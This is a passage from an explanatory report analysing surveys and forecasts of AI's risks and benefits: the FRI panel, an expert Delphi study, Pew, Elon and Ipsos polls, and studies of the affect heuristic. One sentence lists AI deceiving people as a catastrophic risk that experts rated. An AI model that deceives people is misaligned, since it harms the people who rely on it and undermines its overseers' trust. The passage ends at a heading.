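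On the other hand, rapid progress would prevent 1.15 million deaths from the three diseases in 2050. If it prevented that many every year for 50 years, it would save 57.5 million lives.

The two totals are nearly equal only because of what the calculation includes:

- The 0.8 billion is a minimum. If the catastrophe killed half of humanity, about 4 billion people, the expected deaths would be 320 million. If it killed everyone, there would also be no future generations.
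- The benefits cover only three diseases, and leave out cancer, heart disease and anything AI does before 2050.
- The gap between slow and rapid progress might not last 50 years. If slower AI led to the same treatments in 2070, rapid progress would bring the benefit forward by a couple of decades and then stop adding to it.

Counting years of life instead of deaths can change whether the gains or the losses from rapid progress are larger. If about 350 million Americans each lived ten years longer, they would gain 3.5 billion years of life. If each of the 64 million expected deaths took away 40 years of life, the expected loss would be about 2.6 billion years, less than the gain. But if the catastrophe killed half of humanity, the expected loss would be 12.8 billion years, far more than the gain.

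Moving from slow to rapid progress raises both the expected harm and the expected benefit. Someone could accept all the panel's forecasts and still not know whether rapid progress would be good or bad on balance. That depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill, which benefits they count and how much they care about people who haven't been born.

The calculation also combines medians that may come from different people. Half the panel could be mostly fearful and the other half mostly hopeful, even though the medians together look like the views of one ambivalent expert.

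### Why the gap isn't the effect of going faster

The extra 8-point risk of catastrophe in the rapid-progress scenario may not all be caused by rapid progress. FRI says only that the scenarios "partially identify" the added risk. A forecaster who assumes rapid progress may also infer other things about the world, which can change her forecast even if the speed itself has no effect.

For example, suppose governments are equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. If they are careful, rapid progress has a 10 percent chance and catastrophe a 2 percent chance. If they are careless, rapid progress has a 50 percent chance and catastrophe a 10 percent chance. In each case, the chance of catastrophe is the same whether progress is rapid or slow.

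Yet someone who learns that progress was rapid should suspect that governments were careless. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe is then (0.05 × 2 + 0.25 × 10)/0.30, or about 8.7 percent. If progress wasn't rapid, it is (0.45 × 2 + 0.25 × 10)/0.70, or about 4.9 percent. The estimate is almost twice as high with rapid progress, but slowing AI down wouldn't reduce the risk if governments stayed careless.

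The error can also go the other way. A war that destroyed the factories making advanced chips would slow AI down and kill many people. Slow progress would then coincide with more deaths, but the war would have caused both.

FRI's cybercrime forecasts contain a likely example. Panelists answered in May and June 2026, and the median expert expected 2026 losses of $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. Faster progress in the second half of the year might explain some of that gap. But panelists may also have taken rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already more useful to criminals than they had thought.

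Under rapid progress, the experts in Karger and colleagues' study expected far fewer American adults to be in the labour force by 2050, but AI accounts for only about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs. Much of the rest would happen anyway as the population ages, so comparing the forecast with today's figures would overstate AI's effect.

This matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to slow AI down, but less for finding out how people's views fit together. If a panelist becomes more worried when she assumes rapid progress, her view of the danger depends on her view of the progress, whether she thinks rapid progress would cause the danger or only be evidence of it.

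### A study that asked only about harm

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran the study in late 2025. They used three rounds of the *Delphi method*, in which experts give their ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others said, and can then change their minds.

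For each risk they knew about, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest figures were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, and 21 percent for people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

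These figures are far higher than FRI's 0.08 to 1 percent by 2030, mostly because the threshold for a "catastrophe" is much lower here. An event counts if it causes more than a million deaths, compared with about 800 million for FRI. It also counts if it causes more than $100 billion in financial losses, or enormous damage to something like democracy or privacy. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their measure a million deaths is about 100 times as bad as $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

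The definition probably doesn't explain the whole difference. FRI's smaller disaster also had a $100 billion threshold, and needed only 50 deaths. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Those figures imply a chance of about 16 percent by 2031, less than the 21.5 percent the Delphi experts gave to a single kind of risk. The Delphi experts may have been thinking of damage to democracy, which FRI's question left out. People who specialise in a particular danger may also worry about it more than other experts do.

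The study's results are easy to misread. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the chances of the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the risks probably overlap and the researchers didn't ask about the combined chance. If each risk had a 10 percent chance, that calculation would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", although an expert could have been thinking of a financial loss in which nobody died.

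Saeri and colleagues also asked what would happen if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective steps to reduce the risks. The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to about 12 percent, and their estimate of the chance from companies and countries racing each other fell from 16.6 to 7 percent. They became much less worried without being asked to assume that AI would be less capable, but the question didn't hold AI's progress fixed either. Each expert had to imagine the steps, and some may have imagined steps that slowed progress.

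Even with those steps, the experts gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The study can't show whether they expect AI to be good or bad on balance, because its main questions are all about harm. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) lists three: which risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable and who is most responsible for dealing with them. Amodei, who gives catastrophe a 10 to 25 percent chance and hopes AI will double the human lifespan, could give the same answers as somebody who expects no benefits.

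One of the five most severe risks in the study was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Experts who worry about how AI's benefits will be distributed presumably expect AI to have benefits.

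## Polls of the public and of technology experts by Pew, Ipsos and Elon University

Around the start of 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology experts whether AI would change "the essence of being human" for better or worse over the next decade and, in a separate question, how large the change would be. *Being Human in 2035* reports their answers. In July 2025 the center asked 1,005 American adults nearly the same questions and published their answers in *Methodology and topline findings* (2025).

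| Question | Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much change? | No noticeable change | 3% | 3% |
| | Minor | 5% | 7% |
| | Clear and distinct | 31% | 38% |
| | Deep and meaningful | 38% | 34% |
| | Fundamental, revolutionary | 23% | 18% |
| Better or worse? | Mostly better for most people | 16% | 9% |
| | Mostly worse for most people | 23% | 25% |
| | Better and worse about equally | 50% | 41% |
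| | Little or no change | 6% | 5% |
| | Don't know | 5% | 20% |

Sixty-one percent of the experts expected deep or revolutionary change, but only 39 percent thought the change would be mostly good or mostly bad. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 22 percent expected deep or revolutionary change but did not think it would be mostly good or mostly bad. That is more than a third of those who expected such change.

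The public expected somewhat less change than the experts and was less hopeful about it. Among people who picked a side, 41 percent of the experts and 26 percent of the public chose "better". But the two groups look more alike when people who didn't know are excluded, with 53 percent of the remaining experts and 51 percent of the remaining public expecting an even mixture.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center reported that the public expects changes in many human capacities to be "potent and mostly negative". But most people who expected a large change did not choose "mostly worse" on the overall question. Only 25 percent of the public chose that answer, while 52 percent expected deep or revolutionary change. Even if everyone who chose "mostly worse" also expected change on that scale, they would make up less than half of the people who did.

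The two questions differ in wording. The better-or-worse question is about "most people in the world", while the question about the size of the change is about "digitally connected people", so someone could expect AI to transform office workers in Boston and do nothing for farmers in Malawi. The experts' version of the better-or-worse question also begins with "how much" AI will change people, although the answers are mostly about direction. The public's version is about large language models (LLMs), while the experts' version covers AI and related technologies.

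Both questions are also about how people think and behave, which is only part of what AI might change. A new malaria drug, for example, could save many thousands of lives a year without changing anyone's values or sense of self.

The experts aren't a random sample. The center sent its questions to more than 2,000 people, many of whom it knew from earlier studies, and encouraged them to share the link. In all, 301 people answered at least one question, and between 250 and 260 answered each question in the table. Respondents included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the author and futurist David Brin, and professors, consultants and marketing people. Someone who thinks AI will hardly change human nature has little reason to answer a long questionnaire about it, so the 61 percent may be too high. The public survey is more reliable because the polling firm SSRS recruited most of its panel by choosing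 addresses at random.

### Where experts expect AI to help people think

The center also asked whether AI would do more good than harm to each of 12 human traits, more harm than good, about equal amounts of both, or have very little effect. The public expected more harm than good for all 12. The experts were hopeful about three: curiosity and learning, decision-making, and creativity.

The two groups disagreed most about practical thinking. Forty-eight percent of the public expected AI to do more harm than good to people's decision-making, compared with 30 percent of the experts. The groups mostly agreed about feelings and relationships. Fifty-five percent of the public and 50 percent of the experts expected more harm than good to social and emotional intelligence. For mental well-being, the figures were 42 percent of the public and 45 percent of the experts.

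These answers allow a rough check on whether people expect more change in the areas where they are more hopeful. Hopefulness about each trait can be measured as the share of experts who expected mostly good minus the share who expected mostly harm. Across the 12 traits, this measure has a correlation of −0.62 with the share who expected little or no change, so fewer experts tended to expect little or no change in the traits they were more hopeful about.

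The apparent, fairly strong link between how much change experts expect and whether they expect it to be good comes entirely from the three traits they were hopeful about. Among the other nine, the correlation is slightly positive, at 0.17. On average, fewer than 4 percent of experts expected little or no change in the three hopeful cases, compared with nearly 11 percent for the other nine. For the public, the correlation across all 12 traits is only −0.15.

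A simpler explanation is that people already use chatbots to learn things, make decisions and come up with ideas, so they can more easily imagine AI affecting those abilities than affecting their trust in shared values. The share who expected little or no change is also a crude measure of how much change people expect, because it doesn't distinguish those who expect modest change from those who expect radical change.

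### A much larger role, with satisfaction evenly split

Elon's center questioned experts again between December 2025 and February 2026. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, report that 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. Another 13 percent thought this was 20 to 30 years away. "A significantly larger role" is a lower bar than the previous year's "deep and meaningful change", so the 82 percent doesn't mean that experts had come to expect more from AI.

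The experts then had to imagine the time when AI had this larger role. Fifty-six percent thought it would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. They were almost perfectly divided about how people would feel:

- 33 percent thought people would be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI.
- 31 percent thought people would be more dissatisfied than satisfied.
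- 33 percent thought people would be equally satisfied and dissatisfied.

At least 25 percent of the experts must therefore have expected AI to influence or control most of what people do, but not expected people to be mostly dissatisfied. This is another case of people agreeing that AI will matter a lot but disagreeing about how well it will go. It's a loose example, though, because "influence" or "control" could mean anything from a phone suggesting a restaurant to a machine deciding who goes to prison.

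Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether AI is good for people. Many of the experts wrote that most people would passively accept AI's influence. An expert who fears that people will stop making their own decisions might expect them to be satisfied, and think their satisfaction makes the problem worse.

The sample has the same weakness as the earlier one. The center invited more than 4,000 people, and 386 answered at least part of the questionnaire. The center told them to think about a world where AI plays a significantly larger role than it does today.

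### Why a link between countries isn't a link between people

The polling company Ipsos asks people in its AI Monitor whether AI excites them and, separately, whether it makes them nervous. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, on average across 30 countries in the 2025 edition, 52 percent of people were excited about products and services that use AI and 53 percent were nervous about them. These add up to 105 percent, so at least 5 percent of people in the average country must have felt both.

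Ipsos also found that the countries where people are most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where people most expect it to help their economy. Excitement and expected economic benefit are both mainly about whether AI will be good, so this finding is little evidence about whether people who expect more change are more hopeful.

Even if countries that expected more change from AI also expected more benefit, the people within them might show the opposite pattern. Suppose that people in three countries rate how much change and how much benefit they expect, each from 0 to 10. In every country, half the people give one pair of answers and half give the other:

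| Country | Half the people | The other half | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Change 6, benefit 2 | Change 2, benefit 6 | Change 4, benefit 4 |
| B | Change 7, benefit 3 | Change 3, benefit 7 | Change 5, benefit 5 |
| C | Change 8, benefit 4 | Change 4, benefit 8 | Change 6, benefit 6 |

The national averages for expected change and expected benefit have a correlation of +1. But within each of the three countries, people who expect more change expect less benefit, and the correlation across everyone in them is −0.71, assuming the countries are the same size.

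This could happen if something about a country led people there to give higher answers to both questions. Perhaps living standards in country C have risen quickly for thirty years, so people there expect the next technology to change more and to do more good. That would explain why country C differs from country A, but not why people within country C disagree with each other.

People in some countries may also be more willing to agree with any statement a pollster gives them. That would raise their scores on both change and benefit, even if the two views were unrelated. It would also raise their scores on nervousness, so unusually high scores for a country on excitement, benefit and nervousness may partly reflect this tendency.

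### Pew's public is far less hopeful than its experts

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) compares experts' and the public's views of AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, which asked about AI's effect on society instead of on the country.

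| Effect over 20 years | Experts, on the US | Public, on the US (2024) | Public, on society (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 56% | 17% | 16% |
| Negative | 15% | 35% | 40% |
| Equally positive and negative | 23% | 33% | 31% |
| Not sure | 6% | 16% | 13% |

None of Pew's answers fits people who think AI will hardly matter. They have to choose "equally positive and negative", the same answer as someone who expects both mass unemployment and a cure for cancer. Elon's survey offered "little or no change" as a separate answer, and about eight times as many members of the public chose an even mixture of better and worse as chose little or no change. That suggests most of Pew's middle group are ambivalent rather than indifferent, although the two surveys asked about different effects and some people pick the middle answer to avoid thinking about the question.

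The experts' 56 percent also depends on the mix of men and women among them. Of the experts, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected a positive effect, which implies that men had about three quarters of the weight in the total. With equal numbers of men and women and the same views, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

Among Pew's experts, women were more likely than men to expect a negative effect (23 percent compared with 12) and to expect an equal mix of positive and negative effects (36 percent compared with 19). In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, women gave lower probabilities than men to both very good and very bad outcomes. A similar difference could partly explain Pew's results, if some of the women who chose the middle answer expected AI to change less. But it wouldn't explain why a larger share of women than men chose "negative".

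### More jobs, fewer jobs or no difference

Pew came closer to asking how much AI will change things when it asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years, because people could answer that it wouldn't make much difference.

| Number of jobs in the US | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 39% | 64% |
| More | 19% | 5% |
| Not much difference | 33% | 14% |

Sixty-nine percent of the public expected the number of jobs to rise or fall, compared with 58 percent of the experts. The public expected less change from AI than experts did in Elon's surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but it expected more on this question. So the public doesn't always expect little change from AI.

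Still, someone who expects 1 percent fewer jobs gives the same answer, "fewer jobs", as someone who expects the end of paid work. Pew's question measures how many people expect a noticeable effect on jobs but not how large they expect it to be.

Expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs doesn't necessarily mean expecting it to be bad for work. In Pew Research Center's polls, 73 percent of experts and 23 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 12 percent thought AI would mean fewer jobs but improve how people do them. One expert was excited about AI automating code, even though writing software was a large part of their job.

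Only 17 percent of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make humans more productive, compared with 74 percent of experts. The public's figure is odd because a person who expects AI to replace many workers should usually expect productivity to rise. If a company uses AI to do the same work with half the staff, each remaining worker produces twice as much.

The affect heuristic would explain this. Someone who dislikes AI may expect it to cause bad things, such as job losses, and doubt that it will cause good things, such as higher productivity. But people may also have understood "make humans more productive" to mean that AI would make each person better at their work, which it wouldn't do for a cashier who loses her job to a machine.

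The answers about particular occupations fit the first explanation less well. In some occupations, experts were at least as likely as the public to expect job losses, which wouldn't happen if people's feelings about AI decided everything. In each group, 73 percent expected fewer cashiers. Experts were much more likely than the public to expect fewer truck drivers (62 percent compared with 33) and fewer lawyers (38 compared with 23), while the public was more likely to expect fewer teachers (43 compared with 31). Many experts had probably followed the progress of driverless vehicles, and 21 percent of the public weren't sure what would happen to truck drivers.

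Experts and the public also expected some of the same harms. Sixty-one percent of experts and 50 percent of the public expected AI to be bad for elections, and more than half of each group expected it to be bad for news. But 84 percent of the experts expected it to be good for medical care. Like the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, they judged AI differently in different areas of life.

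The public is more willing than experts to believe that AI will be able to think on its own. Forty percent of American adults thought this would happen within 20 years, while 48 percent of experts thought it was unlikely. A person can therefore expect AI to think on its own and still doubt that it will make anyone more productive.

### More people use AI, but they don't expect it to do more good

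According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, though Pew changed the wording of the question. But the share who expected AI to have a positive effect on society barely changed over about the same period.

Thirty percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. But only 16 percent expected AI to be good for society, so at least 14 percent found chatbots helpful without expecting AI to benefit society. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026) similarly found that nearly two thirds of Americans thought AI was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking, while daily users were satisfied with how useful it was to them.

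The pattern is the same by age. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Forty-eight percent of people under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over. These figures count against the idea that people dislike AI mainly because they haven't tried it, although using AI a lot isn't the same as expecting it to bring a lot of change.

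Gottfried and colleagues also found that 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly. "Too quickly" combines a judgment about how fast AI is advancing with one about whether that speed is good. Someone who thinks AI is progressing slowly towards something terrible could choose that answer, and so could someone who looks forward to AI but wants schools to have time to adjust.

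### Why 17 percent in one poll and 42 percent in another

In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17 percent in Pew's 2024 survey. Both figures combine "somewhat" and "very" positive answers.

Small differences in wording probably don't explain the gap, because we would expect them to affect the experts too. The experts' figures are almost identical, at 57.5 percent on the institute's panel and 56 percent in Pew's survey.

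Wording could still affect the public more, because people without firm opinions are more likely to choose a middle answer. In Pew's 2024 survey, 49 percent of the public but only 29 percent of the experts chose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure". If Pew had removed both answers and the people who chose them had split in the same proportions as everyone else, the public's positive share would have risen from 17 to 33 percent, still well short of 42. The experts' positive share would have risen to 79 percent, far above the share among the institute's experts. A missing middle answer therefore couldn't easily explain both the large gap between the two publics and the tiny gap between the two groups of experts.

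The timing doesn't help explain the difference either. The institute asked its question in April and May 2026, and Pew's survey that February had found the public slightly more pessimistic than in 2024.

The most likely explanation is that the two surveys reached different kinds of people. In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. The institute drew its public panel mostly from diligent participants in its earlier studies, and by the eighth survey many of them had probably spent months making forecasts about AI. The institute's weighting doesn't correct for interest in technology.

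Suppose half of daily chatbot users expect AI to have a positive effect, but only 6 percent of other people do. About 24 percent of American adults use chatbots daily, so 17 percent of the whole public would be positive. On a panel where 80 percent of people used chatbots daily, 41 percent would be positive, even if the panel matched the country on age, income and party. Such a panel would be very unusual, so daily use probably isn't the whole explanation. People who enjoy forecasting for a small fee might also trust experts more, or be more cheerful about the future.

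How closely people's views on how much AI will change seem to track their views on whether the change will be good depends heavily on which sample of the public is used. The gap between experts and the public in the share expecting a positive effect is about 16 points on the institute's panel and 39 points in Pew's survey. Much of the difference between Pew's hopeful experts and its wary public may come from what kind of person becomes an AI expert, so comparing the two groups could easily overstate how much more hopeful people are when they expect more from AI.

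## Psychological studies of how people rate AI's likelihood, risk, benefit and value

The affect heuristic might explain the public's odd answers to Pew about jobs and productivity. Psychologists have tested it on technologies from bicycles to nuclear power. In some experiments, they change one of a person's judgments and check whether another changes too, which an ordinary poll can't do.

*A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who see a technology as risky tend to see it as less beneficial, and that this pattern is linked to their overall opinion of the technology. Someone who likes X-rays, for example, will probably think they are both useful and safe.

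In the world, risks and benefits often rise together. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, point out that a very useful thing may be safe or dangerous, but societies usually ban dangerous things that have little use. For example, a cancer drug with terrible side effects can stay on the market, but a hiccup cure with the same side effects would never be sold.

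The more powerful a person expects AI to be, the more reason they have to rate both its risks and its benefits as high. People who rely on one overall feeling about AI will instead rate one high and the other low, so their answers will show how much they like AI but not how much change they expect it to cause.

### Judging a chemical plant in five seconds

Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people in a hurry would rely more on their feelings, because using feelings is quicker than weighing pros and cons. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and, separately, the benefits of 23 things, such as cars and chemical plants. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit.

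| Average correlation between risk and benefit | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Within one student, across different things | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across students, for the same thing | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The first row shows whether a student who thinks pesticides are riskier than bicycles also thinks pesticides are less useful. The second shows whether students who see more risk in pesticides than their classmates also find pesticides less useful. The second row is more like the disagreement about AI, in which different people judge the same technology. In that row, the link between risk and usefulness almost disappeared when students had time to think. For alcohol, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

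The experiment was small, though, and the difference in the first row was only borderline significant. Time pressure also sped the students up by only about a second per rating, so the two groups may not have thought very differently.

The second experiment tested more directly whether one judgment affects the other. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short text about each one and rated it again. Each student read only one of four kinds of text, arguing either that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high or that the benefits were low.

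The text about the low risks of nuclear power, for example, described its safety record and the federal inspectors at every plant. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention any benefits.

Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. The texts changed the judgment they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other judgment moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved the opposite way in 23 percent. So people tend to link the two judgments, but many can change one without changing the other, at least for a few minutes.

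Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. These are the average changes on the same 10-point scales:

| What the text argued | Effect on the other judgment |
|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefit rating fell by 1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefit rating rose by 0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risk rating fell by 0.62 |
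| The benefits are low | Risk rating hardly changed (−0.14) |

Three of the four kinds of text worked as Finucane and colleagues had predicted. The exception was the low-benefit texts, which led readers to think the technologies were less useful but not more dangerous. These texts also made the technologies seem less important. The one about nuclear power, for example, said that it produced only a small share of the country's electricity and that other sources could replace it. If people react to AI in the same way, convincing them that chatbots are useless won't necessarily make them more afraid of chatbots.

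Efendic and colleagues caution that neither their study nor the original one shows that feelings cause the link. People might use "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". They might also subtract the benefits from the risks before answering, as some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists may have done when they read "net impact". Under any of these explanations, people's ratings of risk and benefit aren't fully separate.

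### Seventy-one things AI might do

Philipp Brauner, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, and his colleagues have used similar ratings to study opinions about AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 1,100 German adults each rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years.

For every statement, people rated how likely it was to come true, how risky it would be for them personally and how useful it would be. They also rated its overall value, meaning whether it would be positive or negative if it did come true. The scores run from −100 to +100:

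| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars by itself | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| helps criminals who misuse it | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| writes news by itself | 56 | 50 | −4 | −23 |
| improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| increases social justice | −39 | 28 | −6 | −9 |

Across all 71 statements, ratings of likelihood and value had a correlation of only 0.05. People thought some developments they disliked, such as criminals misusing AI, were very likely, but doubted others they disliked just as much. So they showed little tendency toward wishful thinking or expecting the worst.

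Ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.52 across the statements, as the affect heuristic predicts. Together they accounted for about 96 percent of the differences in value ratings between statements. The ratings of social justice also suggest that people's general opinion of AI affects how they judge its results. Most people want more social justice, yet participants on average rated AI increasing it as slightly negative. They also gave negative ratings to AI making many people wealthier and creating many jobs. Some may have doubted that AI could do these things fairly, but others may have disliked the statements because they began with "AI".

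The typical person also answered quickly, finishing the questionnaire in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each rating. If people rely more on their feelings when they hurry, the link between risk and benefit might be weaker in a slower survey.

### Do people who expect more from AI like it more?

Averages for each statement can't show whether people who expect more from AI also like it more, so the researchers averaged each person's ratings and compared people. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, also put the statements to 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany.

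| Correlation across people | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and risk | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Likelihood and benefit | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood and value | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Risk and benefit | −0.64 | −0.30 |

Among the public, people who thought more of the developments would happen were no more or less positive about them. Among the experts, those who expected more were clearly more positive. (The experts' 0.14 is small enough to be chance, but the difference between 0.04 and 0.39 is not.)

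The public's near-zero figure combines two links that work in opposite directions. People who expected more from AI saw slightly more risk in it, which tends to make them more negative, and slightly more benefit, which tends to make them more positive. Calculated from the correlations, the path through risk contributes about −0.07 and the path through benefit about +0.09. They nearly cancel, leaving about 0.03, close to the measured 0.04. A survey that asked only about likelihood and overall value would miss both links, and the two ratings would seem unrelated.

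The experts who expected more from AI saw much more benefit in it but not clearly more risk. They may have entered the field because they believed in it, or their work may have shown them more of what AI does well. The random choice of statements each expert rated may also explain part of the link (0.39) between their average likelihood and value ratings. Experts rated AI destroying humanity as very unlikely (−76) and very bad (−81). An expert shown that statement instead of a typical one would average about 7 points lower for likelihood and 5 points lower for value. Such differences would make the two averages rise and fall together even if the experts' opinions didn't. The data are public, so anyone could check how much of the link remains after allowing for which statements each expert saw.

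The experts also connected risk and benefit less closely than the public did. A person's average risk rating accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in benefit ratings among the public but only about 9 percent among the experts. Experts may find it easier to see AI as both useful and dangerous, perhaps because they know more about particular uses of it.

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much risk and benefit each mattered to people's overall judgment of AI. These are the changes in value that go with a rise of 10 points in one rating when the other stays the same:

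| Rise of 10 points in | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | +7.0 | +6.2 |
| Risk | −3.6 | −2.0 |

Suppose someone comes to see AI as more powerful and therefore raises both her risk and benefit ratings by 10 points. By these estimates, her value rating would rise by 3.4 points if she were a member of the public and 4.3 if she were an expert. That would be a small link between how much people expect AI to do and how good they think it is. But the estimates come from comparing different people, not from changing anyone's mind, and benefit may seem to matter more simply because "useful" is close in meaning to "positive".

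On average, the experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. But the two groups mostly agreed about which developments were better than others. Their average value ratings for the 71 statements had a correlation of 0.86. They agreed slightly less about which developments were more likely, with a correlation of 0.73.

These results may not hold in other countries. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares ratings from Germany and China, partly because long-term government plans may lead the Chinese public to expect AI to be central to the country's success. If so, expecting AI and welcoming it might be more closely linked in China than in Germany.

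### A likely change is not a large one

None of the studies' questions asked how much a development would change the world, and ratings of likelihood don't measure this. Even if AI that tells good jokes were certain to arrive and AI that destroys humanity were very unlikely, the second would be a far bigger change.

The risk ratings don't measure magnitude either. The German public rated AI destroying humanity as less risky than AI writing news by itself, probably because they thought it was much less likely. For the value question, people were told to assume that the development had come true, but they still rated the destruction of humanity (−43) as less negative than AI supervising their private lives (−51). Few people would choose extinction over surveillance. About 230 people rated each statement, and most saw only one of these two, so most weren't comparing the two directly. People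 may have pictured surveillance more vividly than the end of the world.

Adding risk and benefit ratings together is a poor way to measure the magnitude of a change, even though a powerful technology could have plenty of both. With the public's ratings, self-driving cars would score 58 and the destruction of humanity 13.

A person's average likelihood rating is more useful, because someone who thinks that most of the 71 developments will happen within ten years expects more change than someone who thinks that few will. The average is a rough measure of how many changes a person expects. It gives AI having a sense of humour the same weight as human extinction, and it leaves out anything that would take longer than ten years. Among the German public, it was almost unrelated to whether people thought the changes would be good. This is decent evidence that the two views are statistically independent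 in one country. It isn't evidence that people form them separately, because the figure for the public combines small links to hope and to fear that cancel out.

### Hope and fear as two separate scales

The psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway published the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale in 2020. People rate how much they agree with positive statements, such as that AI has many beneficial uses, and negative ones, such as that AI is dangerous. Schepman and Rodway found that the answers formed two *factors*, or groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together, one for the positive statements and one for the negative statements.

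Finding two factors suggests that some people are ambivalent and others indifferent, which a single scale from bad to good can't show. If hope and fear were exact opposites, everyone who agreed more with the positive statements would agree less with the negative ones, and you would expect a single factor.

With two factors, people can also have separate views on how much AI will change and whether the change will be good. If each person has a score for hope and a score for fear, hope minus fear shows whether she leans towards good or bad, and hope plus fear shows roughly how much she thinks is at stake. Someone with 9 for hope and 8 for fear leans slightly towards good, and so does someone with 2 and 1, but their totals are 17 and 3. However, the total measures how strongly people feel, and a person can feel strongly about something that won't cause much change.

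A simpler explanation for the two factors is the tendency to agree with any statement, which may also affect Ipsos's results. Suppose everyone has a single attitude to AI, so that hope and fear are exact opposites with a correlation of −1, and that people's tendency to agree is unrelated to this attitude and has a third of its variance. Because the tendency raises agreement with positive and negative statements alike, the correlation between the two sets of answers would be (1/3 − 1)/(1/3 + 1), or −0.5, making one attitude look like two loosely connected ones. Careless readers who don't notice that a statement is negative would have a similar effect.

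Schepman and Rodway's later study, from 2023, gives some reason to doubt that wording explains everything. They confirmed the two factors and found that each related differently to personality. People who generally trusted others were more positive about AI's benefits, while agreeable people were more forgiving about its drawbacks. If agreeable people had simply tended to agree with every statement, they would have agreed more with the negative ones.

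A better test would separate what a statement is about from how it is worded. Researchers could ask about benefits with both "AI will cure many diseases" and "AI will cure hardly any diseases", and about harms with both "AI will put many people out of work" and "AI will put hardly anyone out of work". If the two statements about diseases fall on one factor and the two about work fall on another, hope and fear are separate attitudes. If the two "many" statements fall on the same factor instead, the factors come from the wording.

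The German ratings avoid part of this problem because people rated risk and benefit directly instead of agreeing or disagreeing with opinions about them. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts, both well short of −1. Random errors in the answers would also weaken a correlation, so these figures don't prove that hope and fear are separate. But they make it hard to treat the two as exact opposites, especially among experts.

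### Changing how powerful people think AI will be

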